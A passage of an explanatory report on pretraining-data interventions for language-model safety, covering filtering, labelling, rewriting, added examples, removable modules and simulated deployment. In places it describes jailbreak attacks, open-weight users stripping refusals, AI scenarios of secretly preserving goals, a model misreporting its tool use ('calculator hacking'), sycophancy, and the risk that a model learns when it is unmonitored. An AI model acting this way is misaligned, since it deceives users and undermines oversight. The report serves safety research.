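To see what the models had learned about toxicity, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. They trained a probe on each attention head, a small component of the network, using 8,960 statements that people had marked as toxic or not. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one trained on none. The difference is small, but the model trained on 4chan text also had more heads with especially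 accurate probes, and those are the heads a developer would adjust to change the model's behaviour.

The next table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. Toxicity is the average Perspective API score, from 0 to 100, of what the model writes in response to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Steering means shifting the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes.

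| Correction after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| An instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

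The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the C4 model without correction, but less toxic after every type of correction. Strong steering made it much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the last row is not a fair comparison. But with medium steering, its toxicity was 8.2 and its loss was 2.85, both lower than the C4 model's with strong steering.

With steering, toxicity fell until 4chan posts made up 10 per cent of the data. Beyond that, it rose again but stayed below that of the steered C4 model. With preference tuning, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15 per cent. The best proportion therefore depends on a correction that the developer may not yet have chosen. Li and colleagues advise others to find their own figure by experiment.

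They also tested an attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 requests to the C4 model and 38.5 per cent of those to the 4chan model. This gap could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on both models.

The experiment doesn't show that developers can stop filtering. Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6 per cent of C4 documents were probably toxic, while the smallest addition that Li and colleagues tried was 5 per cent 4chan text. Adding toxic text is also a poor choice if nobody will correct the model afterwards. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering, and would then have a more toxic model than one trained on C4 alone.

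### Labelling text as good or bad

A developer can also keep harmful text and mark it, so that the model learns from it without treating it as an example to follow. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a method called conditional training:

1. Split each document into segments, which are sentences in ordinary text and lines in computer code.
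2. Score each segment automatically. For toxicity, the researchers used a classifier trained on online comments.
3. Put a "good" marker before each segment that scores at or above a chosen threshold, and a "bad" marker before the others.
4. Train the model in the usual way to predict the whole sequence, including the markers.
5. When using the model, begin with the "good" marker.

If c₁, c₂ and so on are the markers and x₁, x₂ and so on are the segments, training maximises

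log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sequence. The model then generates text from P(x | c₁ = good). It has learned how both kinds of segment continue, and the marker selects the kind it should write. The model could also write a "bad" marker itself partway through an answer, so Korbak and colleagues set the probability of that marker to zero. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives this detail and adds that, for toxicity and personal information, they blocked the "good" marker too.

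Their models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the models' writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The researchers also tried filtering and three methods that change how much the model learns from each segment. They tested each method on toxicity, personal information and badly formatted code. Only conditional training offered one of the best compromises between avoiding unwanted text and predicting ordinary text in all three tests. Filtering gave a better score only for code formatting.

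Labelling worked much better during pretraining than afterwards. When Korbak and colleagues pretrained a model normally and then fine-tuned it with the same markers on up to 1.6 billion tokens, it was still more toxic than the model that had seen markers from the start.

Later results for labelling are mixed. Li and colleagues tried two similar methods, one that attached a numerical toxicity score to the training text and one that described it in words as toxic or non-toxic. These reduced toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On a second set of prompts, chosen to draw out toxic continuations, they reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

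*Safety Pretraining* describes a version for a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers inserted a warning tag at a random 5 per cent of positions in harmful passages. When the model writes, a search procedure uses the tag's probability to detect harm. It considers several possible continuations, discards the half after which the tag is most likely to come next, and chooses among the rest by ordinary likelihood.

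All these methods depend on accurate scores. If a classifier wrongly marks a dialect as toxic, the model still learns to read the dialect, which is an advantage over filtering, but it will probably avoid writing it. The markers also work only if whoever runs the model uses them as intended. A user of an open-weight model trained with "good" and "bad" markers could start the prompt with the "bad" one.

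### Rewriting harmful text

The same researchers also rewrote much of the harmful text in their training data. They started with web pages selected for educational value and gave each page a safety score from 0 (harmless) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, and classifiers scored the rest.

A smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. The researchers instructed it to keep the facts, explain why the subject is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. It used 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and the rewritten pages totalled 100 billion tokens. The researchers turned the worst pages, which scored 4 and 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They also turned these conversations into articles about the ethics involved, which they called moral education.

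One of their examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history connected to racism. The opening the researchers print leaves out Duluth, the date and the fact that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Rewriting can therefore lose facts, including those that help show how widely the public accepted the violence.

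To test the results, the researchers gave each model ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which often weakens safety training by accident. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that still succeeded.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original data | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
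| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and the search procedure as well | about 8% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe. The researchers think the model never learned to recognise harmful patterns and so never learned how to respond to them. This is probably the clearest result against filtering for behaviour. However, keeping only pages that scored 0 is much stricter than removing those that scored 4 or 5, and the experiment doesn't show what the milder filter would have done.

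The later rows also don't show how much each change would achieve alone, because the researchers added the changes one after another. The refusals resemble answers that score well on the test, so it is less surprising that they helped.

Before the mathematics fine-tuning, all the models had refused almost every harmful request, so a developer who tested them then would have seen no reason to prefer one dataset over another. When the researchers introduced the warning tag only during post-training, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 8 per cent when the tags had been in the pretraining data.

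Members of the same team later asked when in pretraining to introduce the changed data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or never. Until these were introduced, the models trained only on safe pages.

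Just after pretraining, the model that had seen only safe pages was again the least safe. With ordinary text generation, introducing the changes after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining worked best. With the search procedure that uses the tags, starting at once was usually better, probably because the model had longer to associate the tag with harmful text. But when the researchers combined that procedure with automatically generated attacks, the models that had started later were harder to break. The best schedule depends on how people will run the finished model and who will attack it, and the developer must predict both before training begins.

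Sam and colleagues found little loss of general ability, with average scores on seven tests between 35.6 and 37.2 per cent. Models given the changed data earlier were also trained on more of it, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate. The researchers point out that more of this data did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the results.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

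Adding text has produced the strongest results for reducing a model's own harmful dispositions. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether a model learns how to behave from descriptions of AI in its training data. The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on 4,174 imagined situations with two choices each. In one of them, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it preserve the current model's goals. For 2,671 of these situations, the researchers had other language models write thousands of documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces something similar. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and each set made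 up about 1 per cent of the training data for one model.

The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any post-training. The last column covers 1,503 situations for which the researchers had written no documents.

| Training data | Situations with matching documents | Situations without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
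| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as only adding the examples. The researchers suggest that the filtered model had never encountered the considerations involved. Many of the added documents, by contrast, show an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it.

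The effect survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that exposure can make a fault easier to correct, although the researchers offer it only as a possible explanation.

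Adding text is also relatively easy to redo. When the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training, the final model chose the harmful action 15.2 per cent of the time. When they added about ten times as many examples, spread throughout training, it did so 13.2 per cent of the time. A developer who finds that the first set of examples had the wrong effect could therefore return to a late checkpoint and train on a better set.

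Training on the good examples reduced the average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The reduction was larger when the examples were included throughout training, although the researchers could not do enough repeat runs to measure how much these scores vary by chance.

The main doubt is whether the test measures real behaviour. Choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task with access to other software, and these models were too weak to be tested on such tasks. The documents came from the same kinds of scenario as the questions. The result for situations without matching documents makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but one language model wrote all the questions, so they may share a style. The added examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment in later fine-tuning.

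A developer who adds examples still has to decide what good behaviour is and which situations to cover. Even accurate examples can teach a model the wrong lesson, as the examples in Tülu 3 did about inventions.

### Comparing the options

Each option requires a different prediction. The sizes in the last column are those of the largest models in the experiments above.

| Option | What the developer has to foresee | Cost of a wrong guess | Largest model tested |
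|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Which text the model will never need in order to recognise or discuss a harm | Poorer recognition and dialect coverage, which may need new pretraining to restore | 1.5 billion parameters for toxicity, 6.9 billion for text about AI |
| Keep | That later training will control the behaviour, and that users won't undo it | A more toxic model than filtering would have produced | 1 billion |
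| Label | Which property to score, and that whoever runs the model will use the labels | The model avoids harmless text that the classifier marked as bad | 1.7 billion |
| Rewrite | Which facts and context to preserve | Lost facts, and the rewriting model's mistakes throughout the data | 1.7 billion |
| Add | Which situations the model will meet, and how it should behave in them | A wrong or narrow lesson and some loss of ability, though the developer can repeat a late addition cheaply | 6.9 billion |

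All these models are far smaller than the ones most people use. Larger models might need fewer examples to recognise abuse, which would make removal less damaging, or they might learn more from the few harmful documents that a filter misses.

Developers can also combine the options, and the best results in *Safety Pretraining* came from doing so. But combining them makes it harder to find the cause if something goes wrong. Nobody has tested all five options on the same model with the same measure of harm.

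### Filtering knowledge and filtering propensities

Casper and colleagues think that filtering a whole scientific field out of the training data is a more durable safeguard than filtering out a niche topic. They suggest that removing data about simpler behavioural tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, does not give lasting protection either.

A plausible reason for the difference is that someone has to supply the missing facts to restore a model's knowledge of virology, while a threat or an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words. A model trained on carefully filtered text has still learned those words, and a prompt or some fine-tuning can lead it to combine them into threats or insults.

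*Safety Pretraining* and the work of Sam and colleagues support this reading most directly, because the models trained only on safe pages were more likely to comply with harmful requests. On the other side of the comparison, the Deep Ignorance models withstood a good deal of retraining on hazardous biology. Longpre and colleagues also found a result that fits, since filtered models stayed worse at identifying toxicity after fine-tuning.

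However, toxicity filters did reduce toxic writing in both early studies, though neither study tested how durable the improvement was by trying to retrain the models to be toxic. Removing text about AI also reduced harmful choices by 14 percentage points in *Alignment Pretraining*. That filter removed a subject but also changed how the model tended to behave, so a developer can't always sort documents by whether they affect a model's knowledge or its behaviour.

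Rathi and Radford's models trained with medical words hidden could still learn to refuse medical questions. This complicates the idea that a model has to see harmful text before it can refuse it. A model may therefore need only limited exposure to a subject to recognise it.

Judging by the gpt-oss and protein results, how completely a knowledge filter covers its subject may matter as much as how broad the subject is.

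It may be more useful to ask whether the finished model will need to recognise each kind of text. A developer can remove individuals' bank account numbers with little loss, but the model does need to know what a slur is and why a joke about a minority is cruel. *Alignment Pretraining* makes a less obvious case for removing detailed text about how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Such text could help a model work out when it is not being monitored, and good examples elsewhere in the data would not remove that knowledge.

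Some documents need more than one treatment. A page from an extremist forum might praise an attack and explain how the attacker built the bomb. A developer could remove the instructions, then either keep the praise with a label or rewrite it as an account of how such forums recruit people.

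## Choosing between acting on the data now and acting later

Developers who remove, label, rewrite or add training text usually decide to do so before they have a finished model to test. They can instead leave the data mostly alone and deal with a harm after pretraining, through fine-tuning, monitoring or limits on who can use the model. DeepMind argued for this approach in its 2021 report on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

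### The case for waiting

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) argues that faults can be corrected faster after pretraining. Training a large model from scratch is so expensive that developers seldom do it, so a mistake in the pretraining data can last until the next run, while fine-tuning can correct a fault quickly. Between runs, facts, social values and researchers' understanding of how to prevent harm all change. Filtering the data may also introduce a mistake, by accidentally removing text by or about marginalised groups.

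The right behaviour also depends on the application. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, but a translation program may have to reproduce an insult to translate it accurately. Someone choosing pretraining data for both programs can't meet both needs, but can fine-tune the chatbot later without having to consider translation.

Even within one product, a model may both write answers and judge which ones are fit to show. It should not produce abuse when writing, but it has to recognize abuse when judging, and filtering toxic text out of the training data makes models worse at detecting it. DeepMind also used Gopher to write questions that would provoke a chatbot version of Gopher into harmful replies, and a model trained on filtered data would presumably be less suited to this. If the developer waits until after training to act, it can fine-tune a separate copy for each role.

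Gopher's results give this position some support. Larger Gopher models were more likely to continue an abusive prompt with more abuse. When the researchers began each conversation with written instructions that included being respectful, toxicity mostly stopped rising with size, an effect that would otherwise have required a new dataset. But the fix was unreliable. In related work, an automated attack got the same chatbot to insult the user and repeat discriminatory jokes from its training data, and the chatbot occasionally wrote that it was ignoring an instruction before doing so.

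Rae and colleagues accept that the case for waiting has to be tested separately for each harm. If nobody can fix a harm later in practice, the mistake stays in the model until the next retraining.

### Where waiting fails

Some harms are better addressed during pretraining than corrected later, even when the developer keeps full control of the model. Rae and colleagues suggest this for leaks of private information and for poor performance in some languages and for some social groups. Their measurements show why the poor performance needs early attention. Every model in their family, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in white-aligned English. Larger models improved on both at about the same rate, so the gap remained.

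DeepMind's next chatbot, Sparrow, shows how much can be corrected after pretraining. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained it with human ratings and 23 written rules, such as not making threats (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. The researchers repeat the Gopher argument for later correction, but they think privacy and social, linguistic or environmental justice need work during pretraining as well as afterwards.

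This is partly because raters see one conversation at a time. They can mark a threat, but they can't tell from a single answer that the model serves one group worse than another. Training on their ratings made Sparrow better at following rules, but it could also make unfairness between groups worse. Rules help somewhat with privacy, since a developer can teach a chatbot not to reveal private information that is on the open web. But the information may still be in the model's parameters, and someone could try to extract it.

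Releasing the weights does much more to weaken the argument for acting later. Rae and colleagues write that a developer shares responsibility for the safeguards in products built on its model, and can meet it partly by influencing how people deploy the model. A developer has little influence over people who have downloaded the weights. They can switch off an output filter or train away the refusals, and nobody can recall the weights. Removing knowledge from the data holds up better against this tampering, although a determined attacker can still put the knowledge back. Open weights are an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma, so a developer that chooses to act later must still act before release.

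### A worked decision

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a filter would prevent 80 per cent of a certain harm but make the model less useful, a loss worth 10. If the harm occurs, it does damage worth 50 before anyone discovers it, and retraining the model then costs another 100.

Let *p* be the probability that the harm occurs without the filter. The expected cost of waiting is *p* × 150. With the filter, the expected cost is 10 + 0.2 × *p* × 150. Filtering is cheaper when

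*p* > 10 ÷ (0.8 × 150) ≈ 8.3%

Waiting has the lower expected loss at a probability of 5 per cent (7.5, against 11.5 for filtering), but filtering has the lower expected loss at 20 per cent (16, against 30 for waiting).

The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Situation | Calculation | Filter if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 ÷ (0.8 × 150) | 8.3% |
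| The filter prevents only a third of the harm | 10 ÷ (0.33 × 150) | 20% |
| Fine-tuning can fix the fault for 5, so no retraining is necessary | 10 ÷ (0.8 × 55) | 23% |
| Open weights: the harm continues after discovery and does another 250 of damage | 10 ÷ (0.8 × 400) | 3.1% |
| Open weights, and users' retraining halves the filter's protection | 10 ÷ (0.4 × 400) | 6.3% |
| As above, and the filter costs 15 in lost usefulness | 15 ÷ (0.4 × 400) | 9.4% |

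The third row is roughly the Gopher argument in numbers. When later correction is easy and works, a developer should filter only for fairly likely harms. Open weights lower that threshold of likelihood, because copies already in circulation keep doing damage after the developer publishes a better version. But the last two rows show that the threshold can rise again. A filter protects less if attackers can retrain the model, and it has greater drawbacks if the developer can't offer a fuller version to the people who need one. With those changes, the threshold ends up slightly above where it started.

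A developer that counts only its own losses in this calculation will wait too long, because the damage mostly falls on other people. The calculation also requires measuring a virologist's inconvenience and a stranger's injury in the same units. The 80 per cent figure refers to harm, but the experiments on filtering mostly measure test scores, and nobody knows what share of real attacks a lower score would prevent.

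A developer can't calculate the expected benefit of a filter against a harm that nobody has named. The calculation needs the probability of a particular harm, the damage it would do and the share of that damage the filter would prevent. A developer might reasonably guess that one model in five will go wrong in some way nobody expected, but that wouldn't help it choose a filter, because filtering out virology, for example, wouldn't stop a model from flattering its users.

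The developer can still reduce both costs of an unforeseen harm. If it can redo just the last stage of training from a saved checkpoint for 15, instead of repeating the whole run for 100, the harm costs 65 instead of 150. This works for any harm, whether or not the developer predicted it, as long as the faulty data went in after the checkpoint. Finding the harm sooner also reduces the remaining 50.

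### Knowledge in removable modules

A developer can also postpone the decision about removal by storing sensitive knowledge in modules that are easy to delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of the researchers were at AE Studio, a software company, which collaborated with Anthropic on the paper.

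A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a block of ordinary neurons. GRAM adds a few small extra blocks, or modules, beside it, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the whole group is

output = core(*x*) + m₁ × module₁(*x*) + m₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

where *x* is the input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

The label on each batch of training text decides which parts learn from it:

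- For text on a sensitive subject, such as virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result. The rest of the model learns from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment.
- For ordinary text, the core learns as usual. Occasionally the program also switches on a module at random, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.

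After training, the developer deletes a module to remove its subject.

Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same prediction error ÷ that model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training.

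The first test of GRAM used two million synthetic children's stories and a model with 26 million parameters. Four of the 48 story topics each had their own module. The ratio for stories about alien encounters was 0.99 with their module switched on, the same as for a model trained on data that included them. The ratio for stories about deadlines was 0.61 with their module deleted, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on them. On the other 44 topics, the ratio was 0.94 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering. The ratio is well above zero even for a topic the model wasn't taught, because a story about a deadline is mostly ordinary English.

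The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The researchers added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting GRAM's modules removed these subjects about as well as filtering did. GRAM needed one training run to produce five versions of the model, one with no sensitive subject and four with one each, while filtering needed five runs. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and virology performance was just as good with all four on as with only the virology module on.

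The researchers then compared GRAM with filtering when half the training data had no labels. A filter has to treat unlabelled text as ordinary, so the model learns from any virology in it. GRAM leaves every module switched on for such text. A module already specialised in virology seems to absorb most of what the model learns from further virology, and the developer removes that knowledge by deleting the module. The ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

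This matters because real classifiers miss documents. But the researchers dropped labels at random. If a classifier instead missed a whole branch of virology, the module might never learn to absorb it. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the topics they would like to see studied.

Models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters gave similar results, and the gap between removed and retained subjects widened with size. Each result at 2 billion parameters and above comes from a single run. The gap is relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The researchers tested resistance to tampering by retraining the models on only about half a million tokens, as an attacker with little data might. They measured prediction error, not what anyone could do with the models. They also did not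 turn the models into assistants, and the post-training needed to do so could blur the separation between modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure that it ever will.

GRAM lets a developer postpone removing a subject from the model, but the developer must still name the subject before training and label at least some of the documents about it. A harm that nobody thought of therefore has no module to delete. The method is more helpful in doubtful cases, because a developer who is unsure whether nuclear physics belongs in the model can give it a module and decide after testing. In tests on children's stories, GRAM still separated topics when the researchers increased the number of modules to 20, though somewhat less well.

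### Filtering first and restoring later

Without modules, a developer can train one model on filtered data for the public and another on the full data for trusted users. Each version needs its own training run, so the cost grows with every new group of users, and Anthropic considers it prohibitive for the largest models.

It takes less compute to train one filtered model and then train copies of it on the missing subjects. Roland and colleagues tried this in two ways at 800 million parameters. In the first, they fine-tuned a whole copy of the model for each subject, mixing in ordinary text so that the copy would not lose what it had already learned. In the second, they used LoRA, which leaves the filtered model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each subject.

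Whole copies and LoRA adapters both matched the separately filtered models closely and used no more training computation than one ordinary run. Whole copies are more expensive to serve, because the developer must keep a complete model running for each version. LoRA adapters are small, but switching on all four at once made the model worse on every subject. When half the training data had no labels, LoRA also removed the subjects no better than filtering did. With complete labels and one adapter at a time, LoRA did about as well as GRAM up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers caution that this test suited LoRA, because there was little sensitive text to learn and the models read it only briefly.

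These experiments suggest that adding a subject late is much easier than removing it late. The team also tried to remove the subjects from a finished model with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a model to be maximally uncertain when predicting the unwanted text. Fine-tuning on the same half-million tokens undid most of its effect. A developer who is unsure about a subject therefore has reason to filter it first and restore it if the loss turns out to matter.

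The developer has to keep the removed documents and a record of why the filter removed each one. It also has to notice the loss, which is hard because the users who miss a subject most may go elsewhere. Restoring the text may not restore everything the model lost. The sensitive subjects made up about 1 per cent of the data in this study, and the researchers tested how well the models predicted text about those subjects, not whether they could put it to use. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, fine-tuning did not make up for toxicity filtering, but they did not try restoring the missing text.

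The order is especially important for open weights. A developer can publish a filtered model now and a virology module or adapter next year, but it can't withdraw virology knowledge it has already published. AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed to GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. AE Studio helped develop GRAM and has an interest in its success, but the reasoning about order holds whichever method a developer uses.

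### Making a removed subject harder to relearn

If a developer is confident that a subject should stay out, it can use the removed documents to strengthen the removal. In *DETER*, most training steps work as usual on the filtered data. Every 50 steps, the program takes one step on removed documents that changes the parameters so that the model predicts those documents less well. This is called gradient ascent because it moves up the slope of the error, while normal training moves down.

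The researchers trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the most medical fifth of the corpus, measured in tokens. The reversed steps used only the most medical 5 per cent. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, a public archive, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning this took.

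| Parameters | Document filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, an attacker needed about 20 times as much text to undo DETER as to undo filtering alone. General performance hardly suffered. The models got somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject the researchers wanted to keep, but at the largest size the loss was smaller than with token filtering.

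In absolute terms, the protection is weak. Two million tokens is about as much text as twenty novels, and 0.01 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data. The measure may make relearning look easier than it is, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style without learning much medicine. But the advantage over token filtering had also disappeared on medical exam questions by the end of a longer attack. The researchers pretrained each model only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

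DETER also makes the filter's mistakes worse. When a filter wrongly removes a biology paper, the model doesn't learn from it. If that paper is also used in the reversed steps, the model trains against it. A developer should therefore probably apply the method only to documents it is very sure about.

The reversed steps can begin partway through pretraining. In models with 521 million parameters, starting after 60 per cent of pretraining gave 16 times the resistance of filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when starting at the beginning, although performance on biology fell further. A developer could filter a subject from the start and decide during the run whether to suppress it as well.

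### Checks that can send developers back to the data

Waiting is less risky when there are good tests between the start of training and release. The earliest tests are run on checkpoints. Olmo 3's pretraining and its attached stages took about 47 days, so a test a fifth of the way through would have come on about the ninth day. In the worked example, restarting at that point would waste 20 instead of 100 and prevent the 50 of damage. If the test were certain to find the fault, filtering in advance would be the better choice only if the probability of the fault were above 62.5 per cent.

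No test of an early checkpoint is certain. Early checkpoints are most useful for finding knowledge that a filter should have kept out. A developer can track how well the model predicts virology papers, or how much probability it gives to the right answers on a virology test. Both measures will improve anyway as the model learns English, so the developer needs to compare them with the results for a model that never saw virology. A checkpoint is much less useful for predicting sycophancy or deceit in the assistant that will later be trained from it. The developer can briefly post-train a copy and question that, but a dangerous skill may still appear only later in the run.

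Simulated deployment comes much later and is better suited to behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses it:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
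4. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5, between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about the use of tools. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's existing method, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before. Simulated conversations were also harder to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from traditional tests, only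 5.4 per cent of real ones, and a share of simulated ones much closer to the figure for real use.

Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, mainly because many did. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, which they think engineers can reduce.

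Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find a fault nobody has listed. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, the automatic search found it. This is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. The same approach might have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, which showed up in ordinary use within days.

Simulations can miss rare harms. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. Old conversations also can't show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked. Agents are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and running them on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the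 tools' responses, using about 120,000 recordings of its own employees' coding sessions. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past responses, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

A developer can run this check only after paying for the whole training run. In the worked example, a perfect simulation would prevent the damage of 50 but not the retraining cost of 100, so filtering in advance would be worthwhile if the probability of the fault were above 12.5 per cent. Correcting a fault that comes from post-training is much cheaper. For an open-weight model, this check may be the last one that can make any difference.

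People outside the company can run a version of the same test. Williams and colleagues repeated theirs with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from the public conversations were right about which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time, a little better than guessing. Outside reviewers would need access to the model before its release to run the test in time.

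A reviewer with access to the training run could find some problems sooner. Comparing the answers each reward scored high with those it scored low might have exposed OpenAI's goblin habit before it spread to other models. But the reviewer would have to see what the training program actually used. Someone who read only Marin's corrected code, for example, would not have found the test questions left in its cached data.
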